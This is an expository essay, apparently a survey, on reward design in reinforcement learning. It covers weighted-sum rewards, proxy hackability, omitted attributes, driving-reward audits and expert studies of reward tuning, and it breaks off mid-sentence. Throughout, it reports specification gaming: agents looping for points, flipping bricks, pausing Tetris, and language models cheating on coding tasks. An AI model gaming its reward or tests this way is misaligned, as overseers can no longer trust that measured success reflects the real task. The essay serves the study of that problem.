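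An average also doesn't show what happens in each episode. Suppose the user values an outcome by the smaller of its two scores. The coin flip's average outcome is (5, 5), which is worth 5, but every episode is worth 0. The compromise is worth 4 every time. Mertens and colleagues explain when each calculation is appropriate. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about the average outcome, while a patient who is treated once cares about that one result. A weighted sum can't express this difference, because it gives the coin flip the same score as a policy that delivers (5, 5) every time. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a worked example in which a random mix beats a compromise on average, though a user might still prefer the compromise for its consistency. In medicine, choosing a treatment by coin flip may be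 unethical.

If the agent can switch between actions during an episode, it can get a balanced result in each one. Suppose three actions give (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. At γ = 0.99, always taking the third gives a discounted total of 100 on each term, while alternating between the first two gives about 150 on each. Switching works for a mining company that can move its equipment between sites, but not for the car, because alternating between reckless driving and parking doesn't produce careful driving.

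### When a proxy is safe to maximise

So far we have assumed that the terms measure what the designer wants. In practice, the weighted sum is usually only a proxy for it. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, though a change that raises the proxy return may leave the true return the same.

Their cleaning robot example shows when leaving out a term is harmless. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner, and the reward leaves out the kitchen. If one set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it leads by at least 1 point, and the kitchen can add at most 1 point to the other set's true value, so the proxy is unhackable. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner values it half as much. Roughly,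 designers can leave out details that matter less in total than any single thing they include.

This is the dominance argument again, and it fails for the same reason once the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy reward leaves out only the kitchen. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. A policy that never cleans the kitchen but cleans the attic 60% of the time has a proxy return and a true return of 0.6. The second policy has the higher proxy return but the lower true return, so the proxy is hackable.

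Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the agent can use any random policy. The return of a policy is

J(π) = sum over all states s and actions a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to take action a in state s, with later visits counting less. Every return is thus a weighted sum of visit counts, with the rewards as weights. Unless two rewards rank all policies in the same order, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that change.

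The proof is short for policies that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. If a proxy is unhackable, some policy is best on both the proxy and the true reward, and some policy is worst on both. These two can be mixed by following the best policy with any probability from 0% to 100% and the worst policy otherwise. Suppose another policy has the same proxy return as the 60% mixture but the same true return as the 40% mixture. It then has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the 50% mixture, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy is unhackable, every policy must therefore match the same mixture on both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

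When all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or trivially gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking, but almost any error in the ratios between weights changes it and makes the proxy hackable. Considering only policies with near-optimal proxy return, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. For a finite set of policies, a small change to the reward can turn a strict preference into a tie without reversing any preference, so an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists, although the designer may not have found it.

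The theorem doesn't measure how much true return can be lost by optimising a hackable proxy. Suppose a reward has three terms that each total between 0 and 1 per episode, and each weight is wrong by 0.01. The proxy is almost certainly hackable, but the policy that maximises it loses at most 0.03 of true return. The definition also counts changes of policy that raise true return while lowering the proxy, so a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that training would be very unlikely to find such a policy, and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Experiments are needed to measure how often agents find harmful policies.

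### Attributes left out of the sum

Leaving out a term gives it a weight of zero. The error is then as large as the correct weight, so the loss can be much greater. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose reward includes only some of the attributes that people care about. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. If the robot settles at a maximum of its reward, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to raise its reward.

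Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. Suppose no value can fall below zero and the reward includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The system ends with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the others, a total of about 14. In their own calculation, which starts from high diversity and well-being, the total first rises, then levels off and falls. The same happens for every pair of attributes the designers might have included.

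Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, which is typical when benefits diminish and costs rise. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimisation eventually brings the true value below any given level. The result covers every continuous formula that rises with each included attribute, so changing the weights on those attributes doesn't prevent the loss.

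The theorem assumes that the robot keeps optimising until it can gain nothing more. Actual training often stops long before that, possibly while the true value is still rising. Some omitted attributes also don't compete with the included ones, so the robot has no incentive to reduce them. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the effects of heavy optimisation than to the result of any particular training run.

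Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute constant. Gains on a suitable proxy are then real gains, but the robot has to protect things that nobody has listed. In the second, people revise the reward at regular intervals to cover whatever matters most then. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot changes the world slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. If it may waste them, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome in their model.

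Designers already revise their rewards by running the agent, looking at what it does, changing some numbers and trying again. Hayes and colleagues call this "a semi-blind manual process" because the designer sees the results of only a few weightings and may stop at one that is acceptable but far from the best.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Some researchers conclude that agents should learn from several separate rewards rather than a single number (a scalar). In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) sharpened the debate by proposing that maximising a scalar reward could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. They see no need for a special theory of multiple objectives, since a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1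 for losing. It learned to balance attack and defence without a reward term for either. They suggest that even a reward for collecting round pebbles could lead an agent to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums can't select policies in a dent in the Pareto front and that a scalar can't represent strict priorities. They also find the pebble collector alarming because it resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all resources to make paperclips. They propose that agents learn a range of policies with different trade-offs, and that people choose one and review the choice when something goes wrong. Separate values would also make it easier to see why an agent acted as it did. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it broke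 a vase. A robot with a single value could report only that swerving was worth 3.451 points less, while one with separate values could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the risk of hitting the dog by 0.5%.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities emerge when an agent maximises some reward, and they explicitly separate this from the claim that rewards can represent every goal. Their hypothesis could be true even if no weighted sum produced the behaviour a particular designer wanted. Vamplew and colleagues are right about weighted sums, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. A designer could reward the agent at the end of each episode with the smaller of its two totals, which is a single number and selects the compromise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show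 that rewards that depend only on what is happening at the current step can't express most tasks with several objectives or most tasks that involve attitudes to risk. Rewarding the smaller total gets around this only because the reward then depends on the history of the episode.

The main advantage of separate rewards is that people can see the available trade-offs before they choose a policy, whereas an engineer who sets weights has to guess how the agent will respond. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later one compared policies from several ways of combining the two aims, and some were better than anything in the original study. With separate rewards, someone still has to pick one policy, which means weighing the terms against each other,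 if only informally. Separate rewards also don't help with an attribute that nobody thought to include.

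## Recorded cases of agents exploiting reward terms

Theorems can show that a reward is exploitable, but they rarely predict how an agent will exploit it. Much of what people know about this comes from a few dozen anecdotes. The most famous involve a bicycle (1998), a racing boat (2016) and a Lego brick (2017). The agents found different ways to earn reward without doing the task, and better weights would have prevented only some of these exploits.

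### Progress that an agent can repeat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far away, each lap takes the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer and then the same distance back. Only the movement towards the goal affected the reward, so the agent gained reward on every lap without having to reach the goal.

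Toryn Klassen's 2016 presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives a numerical example. An agent moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point per step and gaining 100 points for reaching the goal at the end. The designer then adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point per round trip. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can earn more this way than by reaching the goal.

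Any bonus below 2 points would make the round trip lose points. A smaller weight would therefore have been enough here, but only because every step carries a penalty. Without that penalty, any positive bonus gives the round trip a net gain, and whether the agent loops or finishes depends on the discount factor and the size of the goal reward. Deducting 3 points for each step back is more robust, because an equal deduction cancels a bonus of any size. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

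The football case is known mainly from retellings. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list of such incidents, describes a football robot that got a shaping reward for touching the ball. It learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible. The list cites Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper on shaping as the source. A robot has to touch the ball to score, but this term rewarded every touch regardless of what happened next. A robot that acts ten times a second could in principle touch the ball 600 times a minute. For scoring to earn more reward than vibrating, a goal that takes one minute would have to be worth more than 600 touches, and a goal that takes two minutes more than 1,200.

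Capping the reward from the term is safer than guessing such a number. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, did this for a team of eleven simulated players that they entered in the RoboCup-98 competition. They bred the players' programs by mixing and mutating those that scored best, so the score served as the reward. Players could get at most 0.001 points for getting near the ball, 0.01 for kicking it and 0.1 for keeping it in the other half of the field. Goals and the result of the match counted for far more. Each term was meant to outweigh all the smaller ones combined, which is possible only because each has a maximum.

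Andre and Teller also measured kicking differently, giving a player credit only if it saw the ball roll out of kicking range, so tapping the ball on the spot would have earned nothing. Each team had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds before it could play an opponent. They don't mention a vibrating player, but any of these measures would have made vibrating a poor strategy. Their team finished in the middle of the standings, with one win, one loss and one draw.

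OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that exploited the built-in score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark and used its score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get nothing directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

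Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, classify the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The targets did work like a shaping reward, but they were not added to any reward for finishing. In a weighted sum, the real objective had a weight of zero, so changing the weight of the only other term would not have changed the ranking of policies.

Adding a reward term for finishing the race could have helped. On OpenAI's figures, a bonus slightly above 20% of a typical human score would make an ordinary completed race score higher than the agent's circling. Longer runs would need a larger bonus, because the agent would have time for more laps of the lagoon. The agent would also have to finish the race by chance before it could learn about the bonus. OpenAI suggested other remedies, such as imitating human players, having people rate the agent's episodes,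 or training on many racing games so that the agent could infer that finishing usually matters. It didn't report trying any of them on the boat.

Agents have found similar loops in other games. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, an agent playing Elevator Action stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the first enemy for a small reward. A program playing Qbert lured an opponent off a cliff, which earned enough points for an extra life, and repeated this indefinitely. Finding a higher score this way is a success for someone testing a learning algorithm, and a failure only if the score was supposed to stand for something else. Krakovna and colleagues make this distinction and add that surprising solutions aren't always bad. For example, the Go program AlphaGo once played a move that astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the game.

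### Terms that measure the wrong thing

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), a simulated robot arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The reward for stacking was 1. Because random movements almost never stack two bricks, the researchers added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it. The grasp term checked only whether the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, because the researchers assumed the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

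At one stage of the design, the software measured the brick's height from the wrong point, and the agent learned to earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over instead of grasping it. *Specification Gaming Examples* identifies that point as the underside, which faces upwards when the brick is flipped.

A larger weight on stacking probably wouldn't have helped. The agent receives each term's reward at every step while its condition holds, so at the published weights, flipping a brick at step 20 earns about 32 points by the end of the episode, and stacking one at step 50 earns about 100. If the weights were similar when the failure occurred, stacking already earned much more than flipping. But an agent that has never stacked a brick has never received the stacking reward, however large it is. Lowering the grasp weight to zero would have removed the exploit along with the guidance that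 the agent needed. The fault was in the measurement, and correcting it meant measuring at a different point on the brick.

Popov and colleagues mention two more failures. In one, the agent picked up the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, because the reward was the same for every grip. In the other, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. If that gap lasts ten steps, the agent loses 2.5 points during it and recovers them within four steps of stacking the brick, but until it has stacked the brick once, it experiences only the loss. This resembles the lingering robot, except that holding on wasn't the best policy and the agent hadn't discovered a better one.

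The researchers filled such gaps with terms that rise smoothly, including one that gives a reward between 0.25 and 0.5 as the held brick approaches its place on the other brick. They trained ten agents with each version of the reward, starting every episode with both bricks on the table.

| Terms in the reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Stacking | No progress on the task |
| Grasping and stacking | To grasp, very slowly |
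| Reaching, grasping and stacking | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| All three, plus smooth terms for distance | To stack |

They also found that the stacking reward alone was enough when they started episodes at random points along the successful runs of an agent they had already trained. Every new agent then learned the task within a million steps. Many of these episodes began close to success, so the agents reached the stacking reward early and often. This method avoids the loopholes of shaping, but it requires a person or a trained agent that can already do the task.

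A robot vacuum cleaner is a clearer example of a fault that changing the weights can't fix. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes a social media post in which the owner describes rewarding the robot for speed and penalising it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. A larger collision penalty would only have strengthened the incentive to reverse, since the penalty applied only to collisions at the front. A smaller one would have weakened the incentive to avoid the collisions the robot could detect. The owner needed to add a sensor at the back or reward speed only when the robot drove forwards.

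The same list includes a case published in 2008, in which a researcher bred virtual creatures to jump. The score was the height of the block that had originally been closest to the ground. Instead of jumping, the creatures grew a long vertical pole and flipped over, which lifted that block high into the air. As with the Lego brick, the designer had used the height of one part to measure the movement of the whole object.

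Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding conditions to the reward. In the Lego task, the brick's top face should also be above its bottom face, and the bottom face should line up with the top of the other brick. They point out that it is easy to miss a condition. Adding the conditions as separate terms in a sum would bring back the problem of compensation, because the agent could collect points for the easy ones without meeting the rest. The conditions work as intended if the agent receives the reward only when all of them hold.

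### When stopping is the better choice

Cases in which an agent does nothing or ends the episode early are less well documented. The clearest measurements are for the simulated robots that stood still to collect an upright bonus. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing and a copy of AlphaGo that learned to pass forever. In Road Runner, an agent killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. Each entry is one sentence long and gives no reward values.

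The weight that helps an agent learn may differ from the one that expresses what the designer wants. Suppose the next level of a game offers 100 points on average, and dying there subtracts 500. Continuing raises the expected score only if the agent's chance of dying is below 20%. A beginner that dies 90% of the time loses 350 points on average by continuing, so it does better to stop, but if it always stops, it never gets the practice that would make continuing worthwhile. A penalty of 100 would get the beginner to continue, but it would also leave an experienced agent willing to accept a high risk of death for a modest gain.

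Andre and Teller's football score has a small version of this problem. Lower totals are better. A player starts with 0.005 for kicking, which falls to zero if it kicks the ball well and rises to 0.01 if it repeatedly fails to kick a ball within reach. Running up to the ball improves the distance term by at most 0.001, so a player that reaches the ball but never kicks it can score 0.004 worse than one that stays away. Andre and Teller don't report players avoiding the ball, and they gave the first generation simple routines for running to it and kicking it, which would have made the problem less likely. They also penalised any player that never turned or never ran forward, but doing each once was enough to avoid the penalty. Making the distance term worth more than 0.005 would fix the problem completely, because even a player that couldn't kick would then gain by approaching the ball.

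A designer can sometimes prevent this kind of failure by removing an action, without changing the reward. A long game of Tetris usually ends in defeat, but a program that can pause can easily avoid losing by pausing. The simplest fix is to remove the pause button. Similarly, the Go program could pass forever only because passing was an allowed move.

### What case reports cannot show

These cases don't show how often agents exploit their rewards. People report a case because it is surprising or funny, and nobody compiles a matching list of rewards that worked. The public list had 30 entries when it appeared in April 2018, and Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 two years later. That growth is partly due to publicity. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post about the list, reports that a wave of attention brought in new submissions. The list also covers much more than reward terms.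 By a rough count, close to a third of the entries involve bugs in a simulator or game, such as virtual creatures that moved at impossible speeds by twitching until the simulator's errors built up.

Selection can also keep failures out of the record. A designer who notices a robot flipping bricks will usually correct the reward, and the final paper may never mention the problem. The Lego failures are known because Popov and colleagues included one sentence and a video about them in a paper on learning from less data. No one can tell how many similar failures other teams fixed without reporting them.

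Retellings also change details. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that their bicycle circled its starting point, while *Specification Gaming Examples* has it circling the goal. Krakovna and colleagues describe the Lego agent as rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, which suggests that the reward increased with height. In the original, the term was a fixed reward for any height above 3 cm. The difference affects the diagnosis, because a reward that increased with height would have given the agent more reward for putting the upside-down brick on top of the other one.

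The reports contain even less information about weights. Popov and colleagues compared rewards with different terms, and OpenAI described the boat's behaviour without testing a fix. Whether other weights would have prevented these failures can therefore only be assessed by calculation. A calculation can show that a reward ranks the right behaviour first, but not that training would produce that behaviour.

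Old cases are also unreliable guides to current systems. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so a reward that was safe in 2017 might not be safe now. More recent failures include grid-world agents that repeatedly collected a step bonus in reward code written by a model, and a search agent whose accuracy fell during training.

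Exploitation can be hard to produce even on purpose. For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and had more trouble than they expected getting language models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize cheating from one problem to another. The GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in separate experiments that trained models directly on examples. These exploits were loopholes in coding tasks rather than in sums of reward terms, but the difference between models suggests that the rate of exploitation depends on the model as well as on the reward. To estimate how common faulty rewards are, researchers would have to examine rewards chosen before anyone knew which had failed.

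## Audits of published rewards and studies of their designers

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published rewards for self-driving cars without knowing in advance which were faulty. They collected 19 papers, including all they could find on the subject at leading robotics and machine learning venues.

They studied ten of the papers closely. Only one fully stated its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode, so they asked the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

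Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping terms, which encouraged the car to stay in the middle of its lane, overtake, keep its distance or steer straight. Each of these is sometimes the wrong thing to do. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten studied closely, and none of the eight separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping. The count of 13 is partly a matter of opinion, because it isn't always clear whether a term is shaping or part of the objective. Knox and colleagues considered it arguable whether two further papers used shaping.

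### Crashing halfway or staying parked

One of their tests compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but a reward function may give the crashing car a higher score. In an example from Knox, a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 point for crashing. It ends with 3 points, while the parked car has 0.

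Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, because in the tenth task the car couldn't crash. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows the estimated returns for five of the nine. The first four assume a trip of 1 km, and the last assumes a turn of about 20 metres.

| Task | Points lost in the crash | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
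| City driving, reward published with the CARLA simulator | 2 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, learned partly by imitation | 1,100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving at a set target speed | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Turning at an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Whether a crash penalty is large enough depends on the other reward terms. A penalty of 1,100 points was too small for a reward that gave 60 points per step for driving at 60 km/h, while 10 points were enough for a reward that gave 1 point for arriving. The CARLA reward gave 1 point per metre and had a weight of −0.00002 on collision damage, which ran from 0 to 1. Almost all of the 2 points lost in the crash were for leaving the lane. For the crash to score lower than staying parked, the weight on damage would have to be more negative than −501,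 about 25 million times the published value.

Six of the seven failing rewards penalized crashes too lightly, and a larger weight on the penalty would have corrected the order. The seventh had no term for crashes, but its designers wrote it for a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

These are calculations with assumed speeds and trip lengths, not observations of trained cars. They leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. In every case, arriving safely had the highest return, so a car that could drive perfectly would gain nothing by crashing. The wrong order matters for a car that can't yet drive reliably, because it may get a higher return by driving badly than by staying parked.

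### How much crashing a reward tolerates

Two of the nine rewards did put staying parked above a certain crash. Knox and colleagues then asked how high the risk of a crash could be before staying parked had the higher return. Suppose the car arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes. Its expected return from driving is then p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash), where G is the return of each outcome. At the indifference point, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

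G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

If staying parked returns 0, arriving returns 100 and crashing returns −50, then driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when the car arrives with probability p = 50/150 = 1/3. Driving therefore has the higher expected return even if the car crashes on just under two trips in three.

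A designer who would accept at most one crash in 1,000 trips would need to set the return for a crash to −99,900, leaving the other two returns unchanged. For one crash in a million, the return would have to be about −100 million. A penalty for delay has the opposite effect. If staying parked returns −20 instead of 0, and a crash keeps its original return, p falls to 1/5, so driving scores as well as staying parked even when four trips in five end in a crash.

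To compare rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted p into the distance driven per crash:

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction is the number of safe trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. For the intersection reward in the table, p is about 0.83, which gives one crash every 110 metres. The other reward that passed the parking test is for driving through crowds. Its p is about 0.96 over trips of 40 metres, or roughly one crash per kilometre.

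Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States could still earn more reward by driving than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the average for that age group, which has the most crashes per kilometre, by 37 to account for alcohol. Even under the crowd-driving reward, the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this teenager would earn more by driving. The comparison is rough, since crowds and intersections are more dangerous than most roads and the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

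### Why a designer might keep the crash penalty small

A heavy crash penalty can stop a car from learning to drive. If a crash returns −99,900, as in the example above, even a car that arrives on 90% of its trips gets a higher return by staying parked. The small penalties in the published rewards may have helped the cars keep driving.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start the car with a reasonably good policy, or keep the full penalty in the true reward and train with a smaller one that rises to the full value as the car improves. Whether a given penalty discourages crashes or driving altogether depends on how well the car currently drives, so one small penalty is unlikely to suit all of training. This seems right, but they did not test the method, and they left it to later work to show that cars can learn from rewards that pass their checks.

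Knox warns that clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, can also shrink a large penalty by accident. In Knox's example, a collision gives −1,000,000 and arriving gives +1. Clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 reduces the collision penalty to −1. If staying parked gives 0, the success rate needed for driving to score as well on average falls from 99.9999% to 50%.

### Eight checks and the habit of tuning by hand

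The comparisons with a parked car are two of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Four checks look for definite faults:

- shaping terms without a guarantee that they are safe
- outcomes ranked in an order that people would reject
- too much tolerance of risk
- loopholes that trained agents exploit

The others look for warning signs:

- something important that the reward leaves out
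- two terms that count the same thing, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill
- a reward tuned by trial and error
- an incomplete description of the task

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards in their driving papers. Each team had written a weighted sum, trained a car with it, and changed the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that this tuning had removed them before publication. It evidently didn't remove the low crash penalties. A designer who only watches cars drive may never notice how the reward would rank a car that stays parked.

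Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every term in money, so that designers don't have to set weights by hand. Some prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. Other terms are harder to convert, such as the time a driver loses in court after breaking a traffic law.

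A common unit also wouldn't correct a term that measures the wrong thing. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, but both average 50% progress towards the destination, so no weight on progress can distinguish them.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

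Trial and error is common outside driving research too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning. Of these, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues suspected that such rewards might be overfitted, working well with the algorithm and settings used during tuning but worse with others. Overfitted rewards would also make comparisons between algorithms unfair.

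They tested this on a task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. At each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only if it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and then it must drink at the water before it can eat again. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

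A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. It is a weighted sum of four yes-or-no terms, exactly one of which applies at each step. The weights [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order, express the true objective exactly, so if a reward of this form fails to express the task, its weights must be wrong.

Booth and colleagues gave each weight one of nine values from −1 to 1 and dropped some obviously wrong combinations, leaving 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents with each reward in each setting and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. If the same rewards worked well in every setting, the rankings would be similar.

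The rankings of rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Apart from ties, two rewards kept their order about 54% of the time, barely more often than by chance. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

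Some of this is expected, because changing the discount factor can change which behaviour has the highest return, as it did for the Hopper. But the learning rate, which sets how far the agent adjusts its estimates after each step, doesn't change the returns. When Booth and colleagues changed only the learning rate, the correlation was still just 0.11.

They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards that were correct for easy layouts of the grid. The correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth pair, PPO and A2C, which are related. With both PPO and A2C, the best reward was the true objective without shaping.

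The low correlations may make the problem look worse than it is. Each ranking relied on ten runs per reward, and if many rewards perform about equally well, their order will depend largely on chance. Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases many more times and confirmed that those differences were real, but the repeats don't show how much chance lowered the correlations across the full rankings.

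### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to solve Hungry Thirsty. Most were graduate students. They chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could train agents and revise their choices. The ten best results earned a bonus of $10.

Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, so even an agent that maximised it perfectly would fall short of the true objective in some layouts. Most of the errors appeared only when the food was far from the water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners.

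The main cause was that 25 of the experts (83%) scored each situation by how good or bad it seemed, without considering how the points would add up. One expert reasoned that having neither need was best and worth 1, that having both was worst and worth −1, and that thirst was worse than hunger, which led to the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. Each number looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

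By a rough calculation, a trip to the food can earn less than staying at the water. Suppose the two are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. The agent walks to the food without getting thirsty, earning 0.3 points per step, then eats for ten steps at 1 point each. It then becomes thirsty and walks back both hungry and thirsty, losing 1 point per step. The trip takes 28 steps and earns about 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 points. If the agent had stayed at the water and drinking had kept it from getting thirsty, it would have earned 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points. This trip is also luckier than most, since at a 10% risk per step the agent will usually get thirsty sooner.

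About 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. One said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food. That expert still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

Nearly all the experts (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone. They could therefore have avoided the errors that shaping introduced, though a harder task might have required shaping.

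The study also found that 15 of 22 experts (68%) had overfitted their rewards. It excluded eight other experts who had tried only one reward or submitted one that was wrong even for the easiest layouts. Booth and colleagues retrained agents with every reward each expert had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted an expert as overfitting if, with at least one algorithm, an earlier reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes. One expert tried a reward that gave about 138,000 such steps with one algorithm, then submitted another that gave about 1,000.

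This definition of overfitting is loose. The threshold is only four steps per 200-step episode, and reaching it with one of the three algorithms is enough. The test shows that many experts discarded a reward that would have worked better in other setups. But it ignored the algorithm and settings that each expert had chosen, so it doesn't show that the submitted reward was better in the expert's own setup.

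Both main findings come from people who had an hour to work on one small task with a known true objective. Designers with more time might catch more errors, but a real task can have far more than four weights and often has no exact measure of success to check them against.

People with no expertise can do reasonably well on simpler tasks. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of a robot or car and asked them to specify its behaviour in two ways, by listing the facts that should be true at the end and by filling in a table of scores. The scores were correct 47% of the time and the lists 18%. Many wrong lists included facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. When new videos made such changes clearer, five other people got 67% of the scores and 73% of the lists right.

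These tasks had no random events and no loops in which an agent could get stuck, and each reward had to work for only one starting layout. Hungry Thirsty has random thirst, 200 steps and many layouts. The difference suggests that people can assign sensible scores but have trouble predicting their total over a long episode. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### Measuring agreement with human preferences

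A designer could catch some of these errors before training by checking whether the reward ranks episodes as a person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of episodes, or of probability mixtures of episodes, and the software compares the same pairs by return. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

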